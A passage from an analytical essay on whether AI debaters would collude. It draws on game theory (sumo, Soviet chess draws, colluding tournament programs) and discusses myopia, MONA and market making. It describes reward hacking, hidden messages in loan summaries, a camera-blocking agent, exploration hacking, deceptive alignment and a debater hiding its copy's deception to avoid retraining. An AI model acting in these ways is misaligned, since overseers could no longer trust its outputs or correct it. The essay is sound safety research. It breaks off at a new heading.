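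The theory of repeated games predicts that wrestlers who meet often should find it easier to collude, because they can punish each other more. The abstract of an earlier version by Duggan and Levitt reported this effect, but the published paper does not find it. Wrestlers in their last year did slightly worse when they needed an eighth win, as the theory predicts for people with little future in the sport, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that wrestlers threw bouts is therefore stronger than the evidence that fear of punishment made them keep their deals. Years later, a scandal over text messages about match-rigging led to sanctions against a number of wrestlers.

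### Draws between Soviet players

A chess player gets one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, so the two scores always add up to one. Two equal players who agree to a quick draw each get half a point, which is what they would average by playing the game out. They also save energy for their games against other opponents, which puts those opponents at a disadvantage.

The 1962 Candidates tournament, which chose the next challenger for the world chess title, gave players good reason to save energy. Each of the eight players faced every other player four times, which made 28 rounds over seven weeks. Five of the players were Soviet. According to ChessBase's *Famous chess cheating tales*, three of the leading players, Petrosian, Geller and Keres, had an obvious agreement to draw quickly with one another. According to *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*,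 the American player Bobby Fischer accused them of this and also claimed that a fourth Soviet player, Korchnoi, had deliberately lost games to the other three.

Agreeing to a draw takes much less trust than throwing a game. Both players get their half point at the same moment, so neither owes the other anything. If one plays on instead, the other sees it at once and can fight back.

In *Did the Soviets collude?*, Moul and Nye (2009) tested whether Soviet chess players acted as a cartel, agreeing to draw with one another so that they could concentrate on beating everyone else. Strong, evenly matched, cautious players also draw often without colluding, so Moul and Nye compared international qualifying tournaments with Soviet national championships, where a Soviet player was bound to win and there were no foreign rivals to save energy for. The results were inconsistent with real competition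 among the Soviet players and consistent with agreed draws.

Unusually good results against foreigners would also suggest collusion, since a mere taste for draws wouldn't produce them. According to WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006), a university news report on an earlier version of the study, the Soviet players did noticeably better against the competition in critical tournaments than their ratings and past results predicted.

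Soviet players won all five of the Candidates tournaments that Moul and Nye simulated. In the simulations, such a sweep had a 60% chance if the players colluded and a 25% chance if they didn't. In the earlier version of the paper, the figures were more than 75% and less than 25%. By the published figures, the sweep alone is modest evidence of collusion. Someone who initially thought collusion was 50% likely should raise that to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.25), or about 71%. Most of the evidence for collusion therefore has to come from the detailed pattern of games.

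On this account, the cartel's aim was for any Soviet player to win. The players may have shared that aim, or officials may have imposed it on them; WashU mentions that communist leaders may have organised the draws. In either case, players would have less need to repay one another.

### Programs that recognised each other

In 2004, computer programs did something similar at a recreation of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which tit-for-tat had won two decades earlier. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with programs that colluded. The game was not zero-sum and had the same payoffs as the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

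The organisers let researchers enter more than one program. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* how the Southampton team took advantage of this. Each team had one leader and many ordinary members, and the programs identified themselves through a fixed sequence of opening moves. An ordinary member that met its leader then cooperated in every round while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a round and the member got nothing. Ordinary members cooperated with one another and always defected against strangers, which kept rival scores down.

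Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, rival entrants Slany and Kienreich count these as 112 of the 223 programs in the competition. The winning leader scored 13% more than the best program from outside the team. It played ordinary tit-for-tat against programs outside its team, so its lead came from its teammates rather than any special skill.

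The programs could communicate only through their moves. An unrelated program playing at random would match a five-move signal one time in 32, and if the signal was the leader's, its opponent would let it win. A longer signal would make such accidents rarer but use more rounds. In part of the competition, noise also sometimes reversed a program's move. If one move in ten is reversed, a five-move signal survives intact 59% of the time. The Southampton team therefore used error-correcting codes, which let a program recognise a partner despite a few wrong moves.

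If an ordinary member recognised a program as another ordinary member but that program then kept defecting, the first began to defect too. An impostor could exploit members fully only by learning the leader's signal, which was very unlikely because each pair of programs met just once.

The leader met each ordinary member only once, so it could never return the member's help. It didn't need to, because the same people had written all the programs to make one of them win. In this respect the team resembled a model that plays both sides of a debate and maximizes only their combined score.

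Whether the sacrifice helped the team as a whole depends on the noise. Princeton CITP's *Tit for Tat* notes that Southampton's programs scored less on average than tit-for-tat in the 2004 results, so the team benefited only because the tournament rewarded the single highest score. But in simulations with noise by Rogers and colleagues, a team of five averaged 2.349 points a round, while the best outsider got 2.218. One accidental defection can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other, but teammates who recognise each other keep cooperating.

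That second kind of gain requires a game with a surplus. In a zero-sum game, a leader could still finish first by collecting points from its teammates, but its gain from them would equal their loss. The team as a whole would gain only if it did better against outsiders or valued first place for its own sake.

Slany and Kienreich also show how easily an observer can mistake an innocent pattern for collusion. In a 2005 league that barred teams, their program came a close second. They noticed that two of the three lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them, and suspected the winner had hidden helpers. But both low scorers had done the same with Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which they knew wasn't colluding with anyone. The top two programs were designed to recover from misunderstandings, and their conciliatory moves had apparently triggered the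 low scorers' exploitable behaviour by accident.

The opposite mistake happened too. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich entered one of their own colluding groups under an invented person's name, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. A trainer who looks for collusion in debate transcripts would face both problems, and an argument has far more room for hidden signals than a series of choices between two moves.

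### What training does to a silent debater

A model changes during training in a way that none of these competitors did. The wrestlers could decide that a loss was worth it, and the Southampton programs kept the strategy their designers had given them. Training adjusts a debater towards whatever wins, so a habit of throwing debates has to persist even though training works against it after every loss.

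Consider a debater that has found a winning flaw in a fixed opponent's argument. It mentions the flaw with probability p and gets +1, or stays silent and gets −1. A convenient way to track its behaviour is the *log-odds* of mentioning the flaw,

θ = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is 0 when p is one half, negative when silence is more likely, and positive when speaking is. Suppose training adjusts only this number. A policy gradient multiplies the reward by the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes with θ. For speaking, that rate is 1 − p, so the push on θ is (1 − p) × 1. For silence, the rate is −p, and the push is −p × −1 = p. Both pushes favour speaking. Weighted by how often each happens, they average

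p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The average push is 0.18 at p = 0.1 and about 0.000002 at p = 0.000001, which is 90,000 times smaller. The next table also gives a rough estimate of how long the debater takes to reach p = 0.5 if every update equals the average push times a step size of 0.1.

| Starting value of p | Average push on the log-odds | Debates until p reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | about 67 |
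| 0.01 | 0.02 | about 540 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | about 5,100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | about 5 million |

A debater that mentions the flaw in one debate out of ten will soon learn to mention it most of the time, but one that mentions it in one debate out of a million will hardly change in a training run of ordinary length.

The second debater can lose almost every debate without learning to speak. Each time it loses by staying silent, the rule makes speech more likely, but when silence is almost certain, the loss barely changes the log-odds. A win would change them much more, but the debater has to speak to win.

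This difficulty is greater for methods that compare several answers to the same prompt. If the leave-one-out method samples four answers and the debater is silent in all of them, each gets −1, the same as the average of the others, so the update is zero. When the debater speaks with probability p = 0.1, about 34% of groups contain both speech and silence, and the debater can learn from them. At p = 0.000001, only about one group in 250,000 contains both.

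Bigger rewards don't help much. The average push is the difference between the two rewards, here 2, multiplied by p(1 − p). If the trainer made that difference a hundred times larger, the debater that speaks once in a million debates would still get a push about 900 times weaker than the one that speaks once in ten debates gets with the original rewards.

The calculation so far leaves out Bob's repayment, which can't reinforce Alice's silence if it comes in a debate with its own update. Even if the incentivized episode covered both debates, an even swap would give her −1 + 1 = 0, while speaking up would give her 1 now and an average of 0 in an honest debate later, so training would still favour speaking up. Training could favour silence only if the repayment were worth more than the lost debate, as an eighth win is in sumo.

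A debater might also throw debates only on rare occasions, such as when it owes a favour. If such an occasion arises once in every thousand debates, and the debater still speaks up one time in ten when it does, the 67 debates in the table become about 67,000, because training seldom gets a chance to correct the habit. But the debater is rewarded for exposing flaws in all the other debates, and since the same weights produce its behaviour in both cases, some of what it learns there may carry over to the rare ones. The calculation has only one adjustable number, so it can't show how much.

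Since the average push favours speaking at every value of p between 0 and 1, this kind of training wouldn't normally turn an outspoken debater into a silent one. A deal to throw debates can therefore last only if the debaters almost never try the better move. Earlier training might have left them that way, or a debater that understood how training works might avoid the better move on purpose. Any case for the safety of debate therefore needs some assurance that the debaters will explore enough. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that current frontier models can reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they have enough information about their training.

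## Kinds of myopia and what each rules out

Debaters may not explore enough during training to unlearn a habit of deliberately losing, so a trainer might prefer debaters that don't consider anything after the verdict. Safety researchers call such agents *myopic*, but they use the word for several properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

### Signal, goal and behaviour

A training signal is myopic if each update depends only on rewards that arrive soon after the action. A goal is myopic if it concerns only outcomes up to some point in the near future. Behaviour is myopic if the agent never gives up a short-term gain for a larger one later.

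A model trained on a myopic signal can still have a far-sighted goal. Carlsmith, for example, imagines a model that trains in ten-minute episodes and comes to want gold coins for all time. A model with a far-sighted goal can also behave short-sightedly. A debater that wants to win as many debates as possible fights each one as hard as a debater that cares only about the current one, unless losing it would bring more wins later.

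Each property also comes in a per-step and a per-episode version. Here a step is one speech and an episode is one debate.

| | Per-step myopia | Per-episode myopia |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Each speech gets its own reward, and later speeches don't affect its update | The verdict affects the update for every speech, but later debates don't |
| Goal | The debater wants this speech to do well | The debater wants to win this debate |
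| Behaviour | It never weakens one speech to strengthen a later one | It never loses one debate to win another |

Suppose Alice can concede a small point in her first speech. Conceding lowers her chance of winning from 50% to 45% at first, but it lures Bob into a claim she can refute in her third speech, which raises her chance to 70%. She concedes the point if she is myopic only per episode but not if she is myopic per step, so per-step myopia makes her somewhat worse at arguing.

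A discount factor of zero makes a debater myopic per step if it applies between speeches, and myopic per episode if it applies only between debates, so that speeches within a debate count fully.

An agent with a fixed horizon of ten steps gives no weight to a reward twenty steps away, however large it is. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step instead, that reward would still count for 12% of its value, so a large enough one could outweigh everything nearer.

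A horizon that moves with the agent can extend past the end of an episode. A debater that always looks two speeches ahead, for example, is already considering the next debate during the last speech of the current one. Distant rewards can also affect behaviour indirectly, because the first action may influence the second, which training adjusts to account for the third. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, warn that this makes the effects of a moving horizon hard to predict, though they expect it to be safer than optimising over the whole episode.

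### Rewarded today for effects decades away

These definitions are hardest to apply when a supervisor rewards a model now for the long-term effects she expects. Suppose a model recommends a pension plan, and the supervisor rewards it the same day based on what she expects the plan to be worth in thirty years. The reward signal is myopic, as in Carlsmith's example of a supervisor who rewards predicted profits. The advice is far-sighted, but the model gives up nothing when the user puts money into the plan now.

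The model's goal may be her approval, which it gets today, or the plan's success over thirty years. Both goals lead to the same advice, so neither the signal nor the behaviour settles which one it has. Carlsmith thinks that using short episodes to teach long-term planning makes goals that extend past the episode more likely, as training on long episodes does.

A small calculation shows how little the timing of the reward may matter. Suppose a supervisor rates saving at 10 and spending at 3, counting everything she expects to follow. After saving, the best next action rates 8, and after spending, it rates 2. A trainer could instead pay 10 − 8 = 2 for saving and 3 − 2 = 1 for spending, pay the second action its full rating, and train the model to maximise the total. Saving then leads to 2 + 8 = 10 and spending to 1 + 2 = 3, the same as the original ratings. In general, if M(s, a) is the rating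 for action a in situation s, the reward

M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

teaches a far-sighted learner to take the actions with the highest ratings. Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

The two signals lead to different behavior when the model can interfere with later rewards. Suppose a third action makes the reward software give a reward of 50 at the next step. The supervisor doesn't understand the action and rates it 1. A model that learns from the total will choose it, but a model that learns only from the rating of each action won't, because the update for that action doesn't include the 50.

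This protection disappears if the supervisor waits to see an action's results before rating it. The code may still use a discount factor of zero, but the signal is no longer myopic because the update depends on what happened later.

### What myopia blocks within and between debates

If Alice cares about nothing after the current verdict, she won't deliberately lose the vacation debate in return for a favour in the pension debate. Losing lowers her payoff by 1, and the favour is worth nothing to her. She also has no reason to hide the exit fee so that an AI system can manage the user's savings, because the user won't move any money until the debate is over.

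Per-episode myopia leaves intact any interests the debaters share within the current debate. If the rules penalise both sides for confusing the judge, or if both prefer short answers, each can still keep quiet out of self-interest.

They may even be able to repay favours within a debate. Suppose the judge scores each exchange of speeches separately in the earlier example, where a debater that tries hard loses 0.2 in effort. If both debaters know which exchange is the last, each will try hard in it because neither can punish the other afterwards. Nothing they do in the previous exchange can change that, so they will try hard there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. But if the judge may stop the debate at any time, the threat that the other will try hard later can keep both debaters lazy, as long as the chance of another exchange is at least the 0.6 found earlier.

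Per-step myopia removes these threats, because a debater whose objective covers only the current speech isn't deterred by what its opponent will do in the next one. It doesn't stop two debaters from having the same goal in the current speech.

### One patient player

If deals need two far-sighted players, a trainer might hope to prevent them by making only one side myopic. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which some players stay forever while others play a single round, knowing what happened in earlier rounds. A short-run player always chooses the best response to what the others are doing now, because nobody can reward it later.

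In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a short-run player who moves at the same time as the long-run player always defects, so the long-run player has no reason to cooperate, however patient it is. The same happens if the short-run player moves second.

If the short-run player moves first, however, the two can cooperate. The long-run player promises to copy the short-run player's move, so the short-run player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The long-run player could get 5 once by breaking the promise, but later opponents would then stop trusting it. As under grim trigger, it therefore keeps the promise if its discount factor is at least 1/2.

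A patient Alice could make a similar deal with a myopic Bob. Suppose she values an AI system's control of the user's savings at 1.5, while Bob cares only about the verdict. She lets him win if he doesn't mention the danger of handing over that control. He gets 1 instead of the 0 he would average in an honest debate, and she gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. After his last speech, she could break the deal and win on some other point, for a total of 2.5. If later opponents would then always expose the danger, leaving her with an average of 0, she keeps the deal when

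0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.5,

which means that δ must be at least 0.8. Bob never has to wait for his reward, so his myopia doesn't prevent the deal. He does need some reason to trust Alice, such as a record of her past debates or an expectation he has learned in training.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that when short-run players always choose a best response, a folk theorem still holds for the long-run players if everyone can see how the others randomise. If players see only the moves the others make, patient long-run players may achieve less. In this example, the long-run player chooses a row, the short-run player chooses a column, and the long-run player's payoff is listed first.

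| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| Down | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

If the long-run player chooses between up and down by tossing a fair coin, its opponent can do no better than left, and the long-run player averages 3 when the opponent chooses left. But against left, the long-run player gets more from up than from down. Its opponents can't see the coin, so it will keep randomising only if choosing up lowers its later payoffs. The payoff it loses to these punishments keeps its equilibrium average from exceeding 2, however patient it is.

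A patient player can use private information to recover what it loses. If the short-run players suspect from the start that it may be someone who always tosses a fair coin, it can exploit that suspicion. Its average payoff then approaches 3 as its discount factor approaches 1, according to later work by Fudenberg and Levine that the 1990 paper summarises.

None of these deals is available if the players care only about a zero-sum score and have no secrets. Each player can secure the value of the game in every round, so neither can get more than that. Waizmann (2022) notes in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* that this holds however patient the players are.

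He then gives the patient player, Alice, a secret. As in the earlier game, only she knows whether Bob owes her 1 for top and left or for bottom and right, but now Bob sees her choices only if he picks a third option, which loses him 2 whatever she does. A Bob who plays only once will never pick it, because only later Bobs would benefit from what he learned. Alice can therefore use her secret in every round and win 1/2 on average. A patient Bob would look occasionally, with losses that become negligible over an endless game, and Alice could then win only 1/4.

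Myopia can make a player easier to exploit. For example, a critic that cares only about the current debate won't use a speech to ask a question whose answer would help only in later ones. Waizmann finds that the disadvantage disappears if Bob can see all of Alice's choices without giving anything up, since he then learns as much as a patient player would.

### Myopic agents that act far-sighted

An agent with a myopic goal can still behave as though it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* explores this with a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that refuses to press it resembles one that pretends to share its trainers' goals until they deploy it, since both give up reward now for more later. The agents in the essay's examples are assumed to want only the current episode's reward, so they should press the button.

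Suppose, though, that the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it infers that its predecessor pressed too, and it expects 1 − 10 = −9. If it refuses, it infers that its predecessor also refused, and it expects 0. So it refuses, even though it cares only about its own episode and can't change what its predecessor did.

An agent's uncertainty about which episode it is in can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button in any episode lowers the reward by 10 in every episode after the thousandth. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that point expects to lose more than the 1 it would gain, so it doesn't press.

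An agent may also be unsure which player it is. The essay describes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each −1, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that the players' actions will be swapped, a lone defection gives each player 0.5 on average. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. In a debate scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the same uncertainty makes every outcome worth 0 on average, so a debater has no reason to try to win. Any slight preference, such as one for short speeches or a visit to Bali, could then determine how it argues.

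In a stranger example, one button ends the environment and gives the agent +1, while a second gives the agent −1 and its predecessor +10. The agent may suspect that it exists only in a simulation that its predecessor is using to decide whether to let a real successor exist. It may then press the second button to improve its chances of existing outside the simulation.

A debater could also have the wrong myopic goal. For example, an agent might want, for this episode alone, not to press the button. Every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

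A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* is less worried about agents that seek reward, because policy gradients push them to defect in dilemmas like these if training includes similar ones. Krueger and colleagues' results with plain REINFORCE support this. The commenter still worries about agents that are unsure where they are, because training may put little or no pressure on those beliefs.

The essay half-seriously suggests building agents with a "dumb decision theory". These agents would always defect against copies of themselves and never doubt who they are. One difficulty is that if such an agent saw that it would do better with a different way of reasoning, it might adopt it or build a successor that used it.

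### The dispute over myopic training

Even if myopic goals would help, it isn't clear that myopic training is a good way to get them. *Open Problems with Myopia* itself says myopic training might produce myopic thinking but doesn't guarantee it. The calculation with the saver suggests that this is because an agent that earns approval for actions with good long-term effects benefits from planning, much like one that earns reward for the effects themselves.

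Critics also object that myopic training demands more of the trainer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer has to recognise a good result, and the learner works out which actions led to it. With a myopic signal, someone has to judge each action before its results are known. A Go teacher would need to understand every good move in advance to train a program this way, whereas rewarding wins is enough to train a program that plays better than its teacher.

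Richard Ngo raised another objection in 2020, which the podcaster Daniel Filan put to David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor approves each paragraph according to how she imagines the book will turn out. If she imagines a book full of propaganda for AI, she may still approve the paragraph that starts the model toward it, either because the imagined propaganda persuades her or because she overlooks it in a book that would sell.

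The supervisor can avoid this danger by imagining less, but then she can't give useful feedback on ambitious plans. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest when the model has to do something its supervisor could not have planned herself.

Defenders of myopic training reasonably argue that it limits the effect of feedback errors. If a trainer accidentally gives a high reward in one situation, a far-sighted learner has a reason to seek out that situation from many steps away. Under myopic training, mistakenly approving an action directly reinforces only that action. Lindner told Filan that the early steps of a plan to cheat will usually look odd to a human, who can rate them below ordinary work without understanding the plan. This check works only if the odd step looks worse than the honest one, and a capable model might learn to make it look better.

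### Testing a short horizon

MONA (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*) tests the case for myopic training experimentally. The update for each action uses only a reward for its immediate result and an approval score for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like but may not base the score on the action's actual consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

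The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for passing them. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers prompted it to write incorrect solutions to leave room for improvement during training.

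With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. As Lindner explained to Filan, it might test only that an empty list gives zero and then write code that always returns zero. It scored well in training, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the coding reward affect the update for writing tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on the held-back tests.

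Easy tests were also correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA model didn't write them. Lindner thinks the language model grading the tests probably also gave higher scores to more thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considers this a fair imitation of a human supervisor, but the researchers didn't try a grader without this bias. The experiment shows that a short horizon removes the reward for preparing to cheat, but the grader's bias may have steered the model towards good tests.

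In the second environment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that followed the rules therefore could not get a perfect score.

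The model with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible under the rules, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's loan as small compared with her income, but for an otherwise identical English teacher it emphasized how little she had left after expenses. When the researchers changed the nationality on applications without changing the correct decisions, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

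The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and the camera was supposed to end the episode when it detected this. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. With MONA's horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in one box as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon that worked without leading it to cheat.

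They also replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with a real result. A separate model, which training didn't change, made the decision from the agent's summary, and the outcome became the agent's approval score. The hidden messages came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the other model's decision. This required no agreement between the two models and no learning by the one making the decision.

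The main drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably have discouraged the move. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They expect MONA to matter more when models can hide cheating from any monitor.

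MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code.

All three experiments are good evidence that a short horizon can stop an agent from acting to set up later rewards for itself. But they tested only single agents, so they don't show whether two agents with opposed rewards would stop helping each other. They also trained agents on each step's reward without checking whether the resulting goals were myopic.

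### Finding where a plan ends

To check that a goal is myopic, a trainer would have to look inside the model or test how it behaves. *AI safety via market making* argues that per-step myopia should be much easier to verify than the per-episode myopia that debate needs. It proposes an alternative to debate in which one model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question, while another looks for arguments that will change the prediction as much as possible. Both models have to care only about their current step, because otherwise the arguing model might release its information in small pieces to collect more reward over time.

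A per-step myopic model has no reason to optimise over several steps, so an overseer with tools for examining its internal workings could look for any multi-step optimisation and penalise it. A debater that is myopic per episode may plan over its whole debate, so the overseer must determine whether its plans extend past the verdict. The essay is right that detecting a plan should be easier than finding where it ends, but it offers this as a judgment and reports no experiments.

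The easier check, which looks for any multi-step planning, is of little use for agents that work on long tasks. An agent that spends hours on a programming project has to make early choices that affect the result much later, so the check would flag it constantly. The overseer would still have to determine whether each plan extends past the end of the episode. This gets harder as episodes get longer, because a plan that extends past the end may look just like legitimate plans until its last few steps.

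Dividing the work into shorter steps restores some of the advantage but lowers performance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But they define a step as lasting until the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment, so a model that reasons for a long time before acting can plan a great deal in a single step.

Such a check would also be hard to apply to the pension adviser, which has to represent the next thirty years even if its only goal is today's approval. An overseer would need to distinguish a forecast the model uses to win approval from a future it aims to bring about.

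Behavioural tests don't require looking inside the model. For example, a tester can offer a debater two later wins in return for a loss now. A myopic debater should refuse, but a far-sighted one that recognised the test could refuse too. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* writes that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to encourage myopia by rewarding behaviour alone, and concludes that trainers will probably have to act on the model's internal workings directly.

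## The myopia requirement for debate

Myopia may be hard to verify, but AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger writes in *AI safety via market making* (2020) that debate "basically requires" debaters that are myopic per episode. He is worried about a single debater that behaves well until its trainers deploy it, not about Alice and Bob trading favours.

### A debater that waits for deployment

Hubinger claims that a debater without per-episode myopia will try to maximise its reward across all debates, not just the current one. Such a debater may realise that its trainers will deploy it only if it behaves well, and that it can get more reward after deployment. It may then argue honestly throughout training and stop when training ends, which safety researchers call *deceptive alignment*. A debater that cares only about the current verdict gains nothing from later debates, so it has no reason to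 pretend.

A small example shows how far ahead the debater has to look. Suppose it knows a trick that wins any debate, but its trainers will notice the trick and remove it after one use. After deployment nobody will check, and the trick will work every time. An honest debate is worth 0 on average, so using the trick now gains 1. If deployment is N debates away, waiting for it is worth

δᴺ + δᴺ⁺¹ + … = δᴺ/(1 − δ).

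With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is better only if deployment is at most 21 debates away. Even if each win after deployment counted 1,000 times as much, the limit would rise only to 87. With a discount factor of 0.999, the debater will wait up to about 6,900 debates for ordinary wins. A slightly far-sighted debater would therefore reveal itself early in a training run of thousands of debates, though it would start to behave as deployment approached. This example doesn't require strict myopia, but a debater that hardly discounts at all is as dangerous as Hubinger fears.

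The first step of his argument is the weakest, because a debater that isn't myopic need not care about reward in later debates. It cares about something after the verdict, but that might be gold coins or control of the user's savings. If anything, this makes the conclusion more worrying. There may be no trainer handing out rewards after deployment, so a debater that wants influence may have much more reason to wait than one that wants only reward.

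The argument doesn't depend on having an opponent. Hubinger thinks reinforcement learning in general probably needs per-episode myopia for the same reason. He makes a similar point about imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. Without myopia, the model might change the person's behaviour to make it easier to predict. In the comments on his essay, he says that basically every major safety proposal built on current machine learning needs some form of myopia. The requirement therefore gives little reason to prefer one of those proposals to debate.

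### A bargain needs two debaters

Another argument for myopia is that it prevents collusion. If Alice and Bob both look ahead, each may keep quiet about flaws in the other's arguments in return for the same favour later. This works only if both gain, so the theory of repeated games applies.

The theory doesn't support the argument for requiring myopia when debaters want only reward and value every win equally, because they have nothing to trade, however far ahead they look. Unequal patience doesn't change this unless one of them also has private information that persists. To bargain, they need some other shared interest. A debater can have a reason to bargain without having a reason to wait for deployment, or vice versa.

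| What each debater wants | Can two debaters gain from a deal across debates? | Does one debater have a reason to wait for deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| To win the current debate | No | No |
| To win as many debates as possible | No | Yes, if it expects to win more often afterwards |
| To win often enough for the trainer to keep it | Yes | Only if it has some further aim |
| To rank first among several debaters | Yes, at a third debater's expense | Only if it has some further aim |
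| Influence after the verdict | Yes, if both want the same kind | Yes |

The two worries can also combine. Hubinger favours a version of debate in which each debater can inspect the other's internal workings and wins by exposing deception. Suppose Bob is waiting for deployment, and Alice finds evidence of this. Reporting it would win her the debate. But if she is a copy of Bob, the trainers will retrain her along with him. If winning is worth 1 to her and deployment is worth 5, she would give up 5 to gain 1, so she keeps quiet as long as she expects Bob to do the same.

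Per-episode myopia would solve this problem, because a debater that cares only about the verdict would report its own copy. Training the two debaters separately might also help. If Alice expected to survive Bob's retraining, she would lose less by reporting him, though she might still protect him if they both wanted the same thing after deployment.

### Predicting the judge's final view

Market making is Hubinger's alternative to debate. One model, the market maker, estimates how likely a person is to answer yes to a question at the end of the procedure. Another model, the adversary, produces arguments to change that estimate. The market maker predicts again after each argument, and the process repeats until the prediction stops changing. Training rewards the market maker for matching the person's final answer and the adversary for how much each argument changes the prediction. The trainers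 then keep only the market maker.

Suppose the question is whether one of the pension plans is a good choice, and the market maker starts at 70%. The adversary points out the exit fee, and the prediction falls to 20%. The adversary then mentions that the provider waives the fee after ten years. The prediction rises to 35%, and no further argument changes it. Training pushes the earlier predictions towards the person's final view, so the market maker should eventually predict 35% at the start.

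The name comes from prediction markets. A share that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs p dollars when the market probability of yes is p. A trader who can raise that probability to q makes an expected profit of (q − p)/p on each dollar spent. For example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 60 cents per dollar. A trader who can lower the probability to q instead buys shares that pay $1 if the answer is no, and earns (p − q)/(1 − p) per dollar. A larger change in either direction is more profitable, so a stable price suggests that no trader has a good argument left.

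A small calculation shows how much an adversary that isn't myopic per step could gain by releasing its information in pieces. Suppose the market maker thinks a plan is 50% likely to have a ruinous exit fee, and the adversary knows the truth. Immediate proof moves the prediction by 0.5. Now suppose the adversary first drops a hint that points the right way three times out of four. The prediction moves by 0.25, to either 0.75 or 0.25. When the proof follows, it moves the prediction by 0.25 if the hint was right and 0.75 if it was wrong, for an average of

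0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

The adversary earns a total of 0.625 instead of 0.5, and a longer series of weaker hints would earn even more. An adversary that is myopic per step gives the proof immediately because it prefers 0.5 now to 0.25 now.

According to Hubinger, the same problem defeated Katja Grace's older proposal to pay a liar whenever their information changed your mind. Paul Christiano, one of the people who proposed debate, concluded that a liar who planned ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more money. Hubinger still counts the need for per-step myopia as an advantage, because of the easier check described earlier.

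But market making gives up some of debate's appeal. A commenter on the essay imagined a judge who can check only the sum of two numbers at a time. In a debate about the total of 1,024 numbers, the halving method from the prime-counting example takes about ten steps. In market making, the adversary has to show about a thousand additions, because the judge has no reason to trust its claims about half the list. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market maker's predictions for each half. The commenter objected that the judge would have to trust answers they can't check, and that on messier questions the arguments might be circular.

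Market making also isn't zero-sum. Once the market maker gives the right answer at the start, the adversary can't change that answer and earns nothing. The commenter suggests that the adversary could earn more by revealing information only some of the time, which would keep the market maker uncertain. Training might then never settle on the truth. The commenter expects self-play in debate to reach an equilibrium because debate is zero-sum.

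Hubinger replied that an adversary that reasons this way isn't myopic in his sense. It withholds information because of how its general policy has shaped the market maker, whereas he wants an agent that takes the market maker as it is and chooses the best action for the current step. He compares this to causal decision theory, which counts only the consequences that an action causes. He adds that an agent with a short-term goal can still be deceptive if it reasons about more than those consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes such an agent, which refuses to press a button because it expects its predecessor to have reasoned the same way. If he is right, debaters must have goals that end at the verdict and must also not reason about what copies of themselves would do, which makes the myopia requirement considerably harder to meet.

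### How long a debate can safely be

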